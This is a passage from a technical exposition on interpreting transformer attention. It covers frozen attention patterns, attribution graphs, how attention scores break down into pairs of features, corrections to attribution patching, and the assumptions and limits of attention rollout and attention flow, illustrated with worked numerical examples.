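The same token can affect the values moved in one layer and the attention pattern in the next. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways a later head can use an earlier head's output. In V-composition, the output becomes part of what the later head moves. In Q-composition and K-composition, it becomes part of the later head's queries or keys, and so affects where that head attends. Two heads linked by V-composition act like a single head that moves information further, but the other two kinds of composition have no such equivalent.

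In an induction head, one token helps determine where the head attends, and another supplies the content it moves. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model should continue with "Sally". An early head copies information about the first "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where it becomes part of the key. This key matches a later head's query at the second "Aunt", so the later head attends to "Sally" and copies the name into the prediction.

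The first "Aunt" therefore affects the early head's output through its value and the later head's output through the attention pattern. If we freeze the later head's pattern, we remove this path from the first "Aunt" to the prediction. The path from "Sally" remains, but the analysis doesn't explain why the later head attends to "Sally".

### What holding the pattern fixed buys

Researchers often hold the pattern fixed despite these omissions because attention then becomes linear, so the effects of changing several positions add up. Elhage and colleagues used the frozen patterns from their thought experiment to multiply out the layers of an attention-only model into a sum with one term for each path from an input token to the output.

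Suppose the attention weights are frozen and each head copies the vectors it reads. In the first layer, position 2 attends to position 1 with a weight of 0.5. In the second layer, position 3 attends to position 1 with a weight of 0.3 and to position 2 with a weight of 0.4. The direct path from position 1 to position 3 has a strength of 0.3, and the path through position 2 has a strength of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so together they carry half of position 1's original vector. If the weights were not frozen, changing position 1 could change all three of them, and the total would no longer be a simple sum over paths.

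Freezing attention patterns also lets researchers study where a head attends (the *QK circuit*, $W_Q$ and $W_K$) separately from how an attended token affects the head's output (the *OV circuit*, $W_V$ and $W_O$). Once the attention weight is set, this effect depends only on the source token.

That separation explains a kind of error that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models. A head can learn to attend back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and to make "mind" and "bay" more likely when it does. This helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the head can't make the effect of "keep" depend on which word attends to it, so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

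### Attribution graphs

Elhage and colleagues' models had no feed-forward blocks, whose nonlinearity would have broken the sum over paths. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a way to include these blocks and applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the feed-forward blocks using *features*, units that are usually inactive and often respond to a recognisable concept, such as being inside an acronym.

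For each prompt, they then build a local replacement model. It replaces the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder's features and fixes the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values recorded for that prompt. Correction terms make up for the transcoder's errors, so the replacement reproduces the original model's output exactly.

The result is an *attribution graph*, whose nodes include the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs. If feature $s$ has activation $z_s$, its edge to a later feature $t$ has the strength

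$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its total input, before the feature's activation threshold. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so the method keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes but only about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

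These graphs trace what information moves between positions but not why the model moves it. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the model answered "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier in the text, but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B next to 1945, but doesn't show how the model recognised that 1945 was correct.

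Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this limitation makes the graphs essentially useless. The limitation can also make a token look irrelevant. When the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect the word mainly affected the attention patterns.

They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it farther away. For attention, this comparison overstates the model's accuracy. A first-order Taylor approximation has the right slope at its starting point, but a model with frozen patterns lacks the derivation's second term and can have the wrong slope even there. In the two-token example, slightly raising the second token's score lowers the output at a rate of 0.21, but the frozen model predicts a rate of 0.

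Even so, the graphs predict a good deal about the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed individual features in that model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. Predictions of how a disturbance would spread were reasonably accurate one layer later but much worse over several layers. Some of this error comes from the transcoder and the frozen rescaling factors, so the figures don't show how much is due to attention.

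Freezing attention remains common in 2026. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does so in its feature circuits. According to the paper, the direct effects it computes are exact but leave out the features' influence on attention patterns. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also treats attention as constant in its attribution graphs, and Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes use fixed attention weights too.

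### Explaining scores by pairs of features

To explain the patterns as well, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break each attention score down into pairs of features. They first train *sparse autoencoders*, networks that write each residual-stream vector approximately as a sum of a few feature vectors. Let feature $m$ have the vector $d_m$ and activation $z_m$ at the receiving position, and let feature $n$ have the vector $d_n$ and activation $z'_n$ at the source. The score is then

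$$s=\sum_m\sum_n z_m z'_n\,\frac{(d_mW_Q)\cdot(d_nW_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}+\text{bias and error terms}$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar formula and points out that the fraction depends only on the trained weights. The input determines the activations $z_m$ and $z'_n$, and therefore how much each pair counts.

Suppose two features at the receiving position have activations of 2 and 1, and two at the source have activations of 1 and 3. If the strength is 1 between the first feature at each position, 0.5 between the second feature at each position, and 0 for the cross pairs, the score is 2 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. Kamath and colleagues found a similar pattern when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a second mention of "Aunt Mary Sue". Features for "Mary" matched features for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other,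 but the cross pairs contributed little.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those features entered the score calculations of selected heads, so the content available for copying stayed the same. The model then produced generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

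They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads cut that number by more than half, which suggests that other heads normally compensate by changing where they attend.

The method also revealed a case in which the answer depended on which heads moved the information. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, information moves from the "banana" position to the colour word, but one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

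The number of possible chains of heads between two layers grows exponentially with the distance between them, which makes it hard to find out which heads carry an edge. They therefore place features at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer. However, this makes their attributions through the feed-forward blocks nonlinear, whereas those in the earlier graphs were linear.

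The number of feature pairs is also a difficulty. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses 24,576 features, which can form about 604 million pairs. It selects 100 key features and then 100 query features for each, leaving 10,000 pairs to examine. This makes the calculation manageable but could leave out a pair that matters.

Other researchers look for simpler units. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space shared by queries and keys into a small number of interpretable parts. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University adds interpretable attention units to attribution graphs. The approach is available for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

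### From scores to weights

Explaining a score doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the competing scores. Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, and an earlier component raises their scores from 2 and 0 to 5 and 3. An analysis of the first token's score would show that the component added 3, but both weights stay the same. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no automatic way to find the important competing tokens.

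In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) address this by working with the attention weight after the softmax. They split each head's combined query and key matrix into pairs of directions, so that the attention score is a sum with one term per pair. Whatever an earlier component writes along one of these directions is a candidate *signal*. They rank the signals by estimated effect on the weight and remove them one at a time until the weight drops below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that sent the signals produces a circuit for one prompt.

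An earlier version of the method used a linear substitute for the softmax and produced much larger circuits. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the new version reduced the average number of edges from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small. However, it also defines the candidate signals more narrowly, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of using the true softmax. The search is also greedy, so another choice of signals might have lowered the weight with fewer removals.

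Franco and colleagues tested whether the signals in these circuits were interpretable by having a language model describe each one, then checking whether the description picked out texts that activated it. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed, compared with only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

### Small and large changes

The derivation describes how the output depends on small changes to the current input, but researchers often want to know the effect of a large change, such as replacing one name with another, which can be very different. If the scores in the two-token example are 10 and 0 instead of 2 and 0, the output initially falls by about 0.00009 per unit increase in the second score. Extrapolating at this rate gives a change of about −0.002 when the second score reaches 20, but the actual change is almost −2.

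This causes errors in *attribution patching*, a fast approximation to activation patching that multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys in the language model Pythia-12B. In many of these cases, patching would have changed an attention weight a lot, but the weight was so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient barely reflected this change.

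To fix this, they recompute the softmax with the new query or key and use the gradient only for what comes afterwards. In the example with scores of 2 and 0, raising the second score to 4 changes the weights by −0.762 and 0.762. Multiplying these changes by the values of 1 and −1 gives −1.52, the correct answer. For all the queries and keys together, the correction takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

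Recomputing the softmax for one changed key doesn't solve the problem of two interchangeable tokens, because each can still replace the other. Edin and colleagues instead compute the gradient as if the softmax had spread its weights more evenly. Tokens with different values then get more weight, so $v_j-o$ is no longer close to zero.

Combined with two other changes to the gradient, this method scored an average of 2.13 on a benchmark for finding circuits, compared with 1.56 for the best of the earlier methods with results for every task. But in a separate test on input tokens, leaving out the softmax change usually worsened the results less than leaving out either of the others. Edin and colleagues point out that the joint effect of several scores is the right measure only if the change being studied would affect them together.

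With large changes, the split into values and pattern also stops being clean. The exact change in the output is

$$\Delta o=\sum_j a_j\,\Delta v_j+\sum_j v_j\,\Delta a_j+\sum_j \Delta a_j\,\Delta v_j$$

The third sum is negligible for very small changes but not for large ones. Suppose the second token's score rises from 0 to 4 and its value also changes from −1 to 1. The first sum is 0.24, the second is −1.52 and the third is 1.52. The output rises by 0.24, because both tokens now have the same value and the split of attention between them no longer affects the output. Whether we count the third sum as an effect of the values or of the pattern is a matter of convention.

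### Links that are idle in one context

Research on Bayesian networks exactly defines a link that exists in general but has no effect in a particular situation. A Bayesian network is a graph of random variables whose edges represent direct dependence. A missing edge represents an independence that holds for all values of the variables. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 1996) describes independence that holds only for some values.

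They call $X$ and $Y$ *contextually independent* given the variables $Z$ and the context $c$ if

$$P(X\mid Z,c,Y)=P(X\mid Z,c)$$

whenever $Y$, $Z$ and $c$ can occur together. The context is a specific assignment of values to some other variables. In their example, $X$ depends on three yes-or-no variables, $U$, $V$ and $W$. When $U$ is true, the probability of $X$ is the same whatever $V$ and $W$ are. When $U$ is false, both matter. The edges from $V$ and $W$ to $X$ are therefore *vacuous* in the context where $U$ is true. To find out what else is independent in that context, one can delete the vacuous edges and apply the usual graph test to what remains.

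For an attention head, the natural context is the query and all the source vectors except $x_j$. The link from position $j$ is idle if the head's output stays the same for every vector that could appear there. To see what this requires, let $\bar o$ be the weighted average of the other tokens' values, which is what the output would be without token $j$. Adding token $j$ leaves the others' relative weights unchanged, so

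$$o=\bar o+a_j\,(v_j-\bar o)$$

Since $\bar o$ doesn't depend on $x_j$, all of position $j$'s influence is in the second part, which includes both its value $v_j$ and its effect on the weights. Softmax makes $a_j$ positive, so this part is zero only if $v_j=\bar o$, which would have to hold for every possible token at position $j$.

A small attention weight on a token is weak evidence that the output doesn't depend on that token. In "Mary Paris who", the last position gives "Paris" a weight of 0.016, and the output is 0.851. Replacing "Paris" with a second "Mary" raises the weight on position 2 to 0.468 and the output to 0.937. Replacing "Paris" with "who" instead lowers the output to 0.787. The head reads very little from "Paris", but its output still depends on which word is in that position.

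Softmax attention can come close to this independence. If every possible token at position $j$ scored at least 10 below the highest of the other scores, the weight on position $j$ could never exceed 0.00005. With values between −1 and 1, the output would stay within 0.0001 of $\bar o$. A difference of this size might still affect later layers.

Other parts of a transformer can satisfy the definition exactly. For example, Xiao and colleagues' feed-forward switch outputs zero whenever its marker is 0, for any input number in its allowed range, so the number is vacuous in that context. The causal mask also blocks links exactly, but it blocks the same links for every input, so it corresponds to a missing edge.

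Researchers can also train a model to use fewer attention links. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a model in which inactive links have an attribution of exactly zero. The model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution along an average edge in its graphs. A link that is zero for one text meets Boutilier and colleagues' definition only if it would stay zero for every other token that could appear at the source position.

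## Attention rollout

Above the first layer, a position holds information from other tokens as well as its own, so reading an attention weight on a position as a weight on the word there can be misleading. For example, after the small head from the first section processes "Mary Paris who", position 3 holds (0.851, 1), and the first number comes almost entirely from "Mary".

Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by combining the attention patterns of all the layers. It estimates how much of each input token ends up in the vector at each position.

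### How much the tokens mix

Brunner and colleagues measured mixing in BERT-base on 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens. For the vector $e_i$ at position $i$ after a given layer, they computed how strongly it responds to a small change in each input embedding $x_j$, and divided by the total over all tokens:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\|\partial e_i/\partial x_j\|}{\sum_k\|\partial e_i/\partial x_k\|}$$

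| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

On average, the nearest words contributed more than distant ones at every depth, although distant words gained influence in the later layers.

The tokens nevertheless remained identifiable. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the vectors back to the input embeddings, then checked whether the closest embedding in the same text belonged to the original token. In the last layer, it did for 93% of tokens. A token can supply a tenth of the influence on a vector and still be identifiable, because the vector only has to resemble it more than the other tokens in the text. But the form of this information changes with depth. A map trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70% of tokens in the last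 two layers.

One can usually tell which word a position started from, but that word may account for little of what the position now holds. The 93% figure measures only whether the information is present, and later layers may not use it.

### Multiplying through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* after finding that raw attention weights were of little help in the upper layers. They had trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, and its attention was almost uniform above the third layer.

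Let $W_\ell$ be the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads. If attention simply copied vectors, a layer would turn the table of vectors $X$ into $X+W_\ell X$, or $(W_\ell+I)X$, where the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream. The rows of $W_\ell+I$ sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it to get shares that sum to 1:

$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I$$

The rollout is the product of these matrices over all $L$ layers:

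$$R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the estimated share of input token $j$ in the final vector at position $i$.

Multiplying the matrices has the same result as following every path and adding up what arrives. For two layers, the rule for matrix multiplication gives

$$R_{ij}=\sum_k (A_2)_{ik}\,(A_1)_{kj}$$

Each term is one path, from token $j$ to position $k$ in the first layer and from there to position $i$ in the second. If 40% of the content at $k$ comes from $j$, and 40% of the content at $i$ comes from $k$, this path contributes 16% of the content at $i$. Each further layer adds a stop to every path. For two positions 10 apart in a 12-layer model with a causal mask, the entry is a sum over the 352,716 paths counted earlier, but it can be computed without listing them. Computing one row of $R$ for a text of 100 tokens takes only about 120,000 multiplications.

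Take three tokens and two layers with a causal mask. Suppose the averaged attention weights are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0.2&0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0\\0.2&0.8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

where the last zero in $W_2$ stands for a very small weight. Averaging each with the identity matrix gives

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.2&0.8&0\\0.1&0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

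The last row of $A_2$ says how to combine the rows of $A_1$ for the last position:

$$0.1\,(1,0,0)+0.4\,(0.4,0.6,0)+0.5\,(0.1,0.3,0.6)=(0.31,\ 0.39,\ 0.30)$$

The raw attention of the last position in the top layer is (0.2, 0.8, 0), which suggests that the second token matters four times as much as the first and the third not at all. In the rollout, the three shares are similar. The first token's share rises because three paths lead from it to the last position, contributing 0.10, 0.16 and 0.05. The largest contribution comes through position 2, where 0.4 of the content comes from the first token. The third token has a share of 0.30 because half of the last position's vector passes through the second layer unchanged.

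Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout matched the effect of blanking out tokens more closely than raw attention did, but warned that the method rests on many simplifying assumptions. Later researchers tested several of these assumptions and proposed fixes.

### How much weight the residual stream deserves

The factor of 0.5 assumes that attention and the residual stream matter equally in every layer. The result can depend heavily on this choice. If attention gets a weight of $\lambda$ and the residual stream gets $1-\lambda$, the example gives:

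| Weight on attention ($\lambda$) | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Share of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

A different token comes first in each row, although the attention patterns are the same.

The balance can be measured. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extends the norm-based approach of the earlier section from single heads to the whole attention block. It splits the block's output at a position into the part $c$ that came from other positions and the part $p$ that came from the position itself, through the residual stream or through attention to itself. The *context-mixing ratio* is

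$$r=\frac{\|c\|}{\|c\|+\|p\|}$$

In models like BERT, this ratio was considerably below 0.5, so rollout gives the other tokens too much weight.

This seems to contradict Brunner and colleagues, who found that a position's own token had a share of less than a third after one layer. At least part of the difference comes from how the two methods add up the tokens' contributions. Suppose ten other tokens each contribute a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and the position's own part has a length of 5. Adding the lengths separately gives the own token a share of 5/15, or 33%. But the sum of the ten vectors has a length of only $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, so the context-mixing ratio is 3.16/8.16, or 0.39, which leaves the own token 61%. Both measures are reasonable, but the first counts each token's contribution separately and the second measures the combined contribution of the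 other tokens.

Rollout also seems to need a measured weight in language models with a causal mask. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* compares rollout with a gradient-based measure of each position's influence in three models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. It measures the mismatch as the distance influence would have to move along the text to turn one profile into the other. Across three text collections, the normalised distance was 0.55 to 0.65 with $\lambda=0.5$, hardly better than the 0.58 to 0.68 for attention alone. With a weight measured from the model, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.19. Gradients aren't ground truth either, but the improvement is large and appears in all three models.

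*GlobEnc* (2022) keeps rollout's multiplication across layers but replaces the attention matrices with ones built from the norms of the contributions. These matrices account for the residual connections and both normalisation steps in each layer. The two normalisations in a BERT layer turned out to counteract each other, so accounting for only one can make the estimate worse.

### Heads, values and feed-forward blocks

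Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads for simplicity. This is a stronger assumption than it looks. The product of two averages is the average over all pairs of heads:

$$\Big(\frac1H\sum_h W_2^{(h)}\Big)\Big(\frac1H\sum_k W_1^{(k)}\Big)=\frac1{H^2}\sum_h\sum_k W_2^{(h)}W_1^{(k)}$$

With 12 heads per layer, rollout treats all 144 pairs of heads between two layers as equally strongly connected, but the virtual weights described earlier may make some of these connections strong and others very weak.

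Averaging also ignores how much each head adds to the output. Suppose one head gives tokens A and B weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each token's average weight is 0.5. But if the transformed vectors have a length of 0.1 in the first head and 2 in the second, and all point the same way, A contributes 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29 and B contributes 0.01 + 1.8 = 1.81. Norm-based variants avoid this error because they add up the contributions of all the heads before measuring the length of the sum.

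The same repair helps with attention sinks. Plain rollout counts a large attention weight on the first token in full at every layer, so a token that adds almost nothing can end up with a large share of the rollout score.

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) describes *Value Zeroing*, which replaces the attention weights with a measure of how much each token affects the target position. The method sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer, recomputes the vector at the target position, and measures the cosine distance between the new vector and the original. It repeats this for every token, then divides the distances by their sum. The results for a layer form another table with rows that sum to 1, which can replace $A_\ell$ in the product.

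Cosine distance depends only on direction, so Value Zeroing can disagree with the norms. Suppose the residual stream at a position is (2, 0), token A contributes (1, 0) and token B contributes (0, 1), for a total of (3, 1). A and B are equally important by the norms, since their contributions have the same length. Without A the vector would be (2, 1), which points in nearly the same direction as the total, and without B it would be (3, 0). The cosine distances from the total are 0.010 and 0.051, giving shares of 0.16 for A and 0.84 for B. Ignoring length is partly justified, because the rescaling before the next block removes most of it.

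The feed-forward block is harder to include. It can't bring in information from another token, but it can amplify one part of a mixture and erase another. Rollout assumes the proportions stay the same. Value Zeroing can detect some of these changes because it compares vectors after the layer has processed them.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing and reports that it did better than earlier methods in three kinds of evaluation, all on text models without a causal mask. The paper also acknowledges that there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model, so the evaluations can't show which method is right.

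### Negative influence and the link to the answer

Rollout multiplies and adds non-negative numbers, so it never gives a token a negative share and can't distinguish a token that counts against an answer from one that supports it. At position 2 of "Mary Paris who", the contributions of "Mary" and "Paris" to the vector cancel, but rollout gives "Mary" a share of 0.25 and "Paris" 0.75.

Rollout also doesn't use the model's output, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, it gives the same heat map for the "cat" score as for the "dog" score. One objection Chefer, Gur and Wolf raised in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) was that a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the class in question. Their alternative starts from the score of one class and passes *relevance* back through the layers, using rules based on Deep Taylor Decomposition. According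 to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of such methods, it outperformed attention-only baselines on image classifiers and a text classification task.

A later version called GAE is closer to rollout. It weights the attention maps by their positive gradients with respect to the chosen output and then applies rollout (*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, 2026).

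The reason this helps is visible in a single head. Let $y$ be the score of the class and $g$ its gradient with respect to the head's output $o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}f(x_j)$. Then

$$a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}}=g\cdot\big(a_{ij}f(x_j)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the part of position $j$'s contribution that raises or lowers the score. Weighting by the gradient therefore accounts for both the values and the output, and it can do so for each head before averaging.

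Keeping only the positive gradients does not solve the problem of negative influence. Suppose the score in the last example is the first number of the vector at position 2. Through the head, "Mary" then raises the score by 0.5 and "Paris" lowers it by 0.5. Dropping the negative part gives "Mary" all the credit for a head whose output was zero.

Rollout also doesn't distinguish a token's effect through values from its effect through the attention pattern. In the "Aunt Sally" example, rollout counts information from the first "Aunt" at the position of "Sally" as content passed on to the prediction, although it only affects where the later head attends. In "Mary Paris who", rollout gives the question word a share of 0.56, mostly from the residual stream. Changing "who" to "where" reverses the output but leaves the share at 0.56.

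Norm-based variants and Value Zeroing also treat each layer's attention pattern as fixed. Gradient weighting is a partial exception because the gradient of an early link passes through the queries and keys of all later layers. Gradient weighting can therefore detect that the first "Aunt" helped attract a later head's attention. But as discussed earlier, gradients may miss a link when a later attention weight is close to 0 or 1.

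### Why positions look alike in a deep rollout

Multiplying many matrices of this kind tends to make their rows more alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, apply a classical theory of such products to rollout. Its main quantity is the *Dobrushin coefficient*, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

$$\kappa(R)=\frac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j|R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

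It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no token in common. Consider two tokens without a causal mask, with attention weights of (0.7, 0.3) at the first position and (0.4, 0.6) at the second. If every layer had this same pattern, the rollout would change with depth as follows:

| Layers | Row for position 1 | Row for position 2 | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.850, 0.150) | (0.200, 0.800) | 0.65 |
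| 2 | (0.753, 0.248) | (0.330, 0.670) | 0.42 |
| 12 | (0.574, 0.426) | (0.568, 0.432) | 0.006 |

After 12 layers, the rollout gives nearly the same answer for both positions, so it hardly shows what distinguishes them.

Let $v$ be the average row of a rollout $R$ over $n$ tokens. Biccari and colleagues show that the total difference between any row and $v$ is at most $2\kappa(R)(n-1)/n$. When $\kappa(R)$ is small, $R$ is therefore close to one row repeated $n$ times. The bound doesn't determine what that row is, since the coefficient is 0 whether every position draws equally on all tokens or only on the first.

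Depth limits the coefficient through the inequality

$$\kappa(R)\le\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1+\kappa(W_\ell)}{2}$$

In a model without a mask, softmax makes every weight positive, so each factor is below 1. The product still might not approach zero, because the factors could approach 1 in later layers. But if every $\kappa(W_\ell)$ is at most 0.5, $\kappa(R)$ is at most 0.001 after 24 layers.

This argument doesn't depend on training. If all positions had the same attention weights within each layer, $\kappa(R)$ would be $2^{-L}$, purely because rollout halves the residual stream's share in each layer. That value is a useful comparison for the models that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict people's ages from 72 blood and metabolic measurements, with one token per measurement and no mask.

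| Layers | Measured $\kappa$ | $2^{-L}$ | Share of variance in age explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.694 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 0.687 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.692 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.689 |

At every depth tested, the measured coefficient was less than twice $2^{-L}$, so the halving alone could account for most of the decline. The models also predicted age about equally well at all depths, even though their rollout rows went from fairly distinct to practically identical as depth increased. Similar rows in a deep model are therefore not evidence that it has learned to gather information in a common way.

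Biccari and colleagues compared the average rows of trained and untrained models, but did not measure the coefficient in the untrained ones. They summed the absolute differences between each average row and a uniform one, a measure with a maximum of almost 2. The sum was 0.13 to 0.16 for trained models and 0.018 for untrained ones. The trained models therefore drew on some measurements more than others, which the contraction theorem doesn't predict.

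It is less clear whether the measurements with large shares mattered to the predictions. Biccari and colleagues compared the rollout rankings with a gradient-based approximation to SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their top six measurements, depending on the model's depth, but the correlation between the full rankings was close to zero. Retraining with different random starting values also changed the rollout rankings, with correlations between them of about 0.65 to 0.80. The researchers use rollout to describe how attention patterns combine, and they explicitly do not treat it as a faithful explanation of predictions.

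A model's vectors can remain distinct even when its rollout rows are nearly identical. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.0022 for DINOv2-L, a vision transformer with 24 layers. Taken literally, this would mean that every patch of an image ends up with almost the same mixture. Yet the model's patch vectors are good enough to label individual pixels and estimate their depth, which would be impossible if the patches were interchangeable. The discrepancy must come from what rollout leaves out or gets wrong, such as the values, the feed-forward blocks, the normalisation and the fixed weight of one half. Instead of a fixed weight, DINOv2 learns separate scaling factors for the coordinates of what each block adds.

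In BERT, the path that stays in the residual stream through all 12 layers has a rollout weight of $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.0002, but Brunner and colleagues could still identify most input tokens from the last layer's output.

### A test on image classifiers

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested whether rollout finds the parts of an image that a classifier depends on. They trained ViT-Tiny, a 12-layer vision transformer, to recognise defect patterns in maps of semiconductor wafers. The model divides each map into 256 patches and classifies the map from the vector of an extra token, so this token's row in the rollout serves as a heat map.

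They then set the pixels to zero in order of importance and recorded the average probability of the original prediction as the pixels were removed. A low average means the probability fell quickly, as it should if the heat map ranks the important pixels first. They repeated the test with MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects.

| Explanation of ViT-Tiny | Wafer maps | MVTec AD |
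|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| Attention in the last layer only | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Grad-CAM (a gradient method) | 0.492 | – |
| Random order | 0.480 | – |
| RISE (covers random parts of the image) | 0.093 | 0.656 |

On both datasets, rollout did better than last-layer attention, which supports the idea of following attention through the whole model. On the wafer maps, it also did much better than a random order. RISE did better still, but it needs 4,000 runs of the model per image, while rollout needs one.

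Jia and colleagues also compared rollout on ViT-Tiny with Grad-CAM on three other networks, where it scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on the wafer maps. This comparison changes both the classifier and the explanation method, so the results for ViT-Tiny alone are easier to interpret. When the researchers applied RISE to all four networks, the scores were nearly equal, so most of the gap came from the explanation methods.

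The wafer result depended on how the researchers removed pixels. When they blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693 in the training run they used for this check, and Grad-CAM on one of the other networks ranked first with 0.559. Zero is the background value in a wafer map, so setting a defect's pixels to zero removes it completely, whereas blurring may leave enough for the classifier to recognise.

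On MVTec AD, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four original pairings of network and explanation, meaning that deleting the pixels it ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence relatively slowly. Yet its heat maps overlapped most with the defects that people had marked, scoring 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other networks. An inspector who looked only at the heat maps would probably have trusted rollout most. These results come from a single training run, but they show the same gap between plausible and faithful explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg described for text.

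## Attention flow

Rollout treats an attention weight as a share, so a weight of 0.4 means that exactly 40% of a position's content comes from another position. *Attention flow*, which Abnar and Zuidema propose in the same paper, treats the weight as a limit, so at most 0.4 could pass along that link. It estimates a token's influence by the largest amount that could travel between that token and the output.

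### Capacities and maximum flow

A *flow network* is a directed graph in which every link from a node $u$ to a node $v$ has a *capacity* $c_{uv}$, like the width of a pipe. One node is the source $s$ and another is the sink $t$. A *flow* gives each link an amount $f_{uv}$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$0\le f_{uv}\le c_{uv},\qquad \sum_u f_{uv}=\sum_w f_{vw}\quad\text{for every node } v \text{ except } s \text{ and } t$$

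The first condition is that the flow through each link cannot exceed the link's capacity. The second, called *conservation*, is that the flow into each intermediate node equals the flow out of it. The value of a flow is the total amount leaving the source, and the *maximum flow* is the largest value possible.

For attention flow, the nodes are the positions at each layer. The edge capacities are the entries of the matrices $A_\ell$ that rollout multiplies, which already include the residual stream. The source is the output position in the top layer and the sink is one input token, so the flow runs opposite to the information. Abnar and Zuidema compute a separate maximum flow for each input token.

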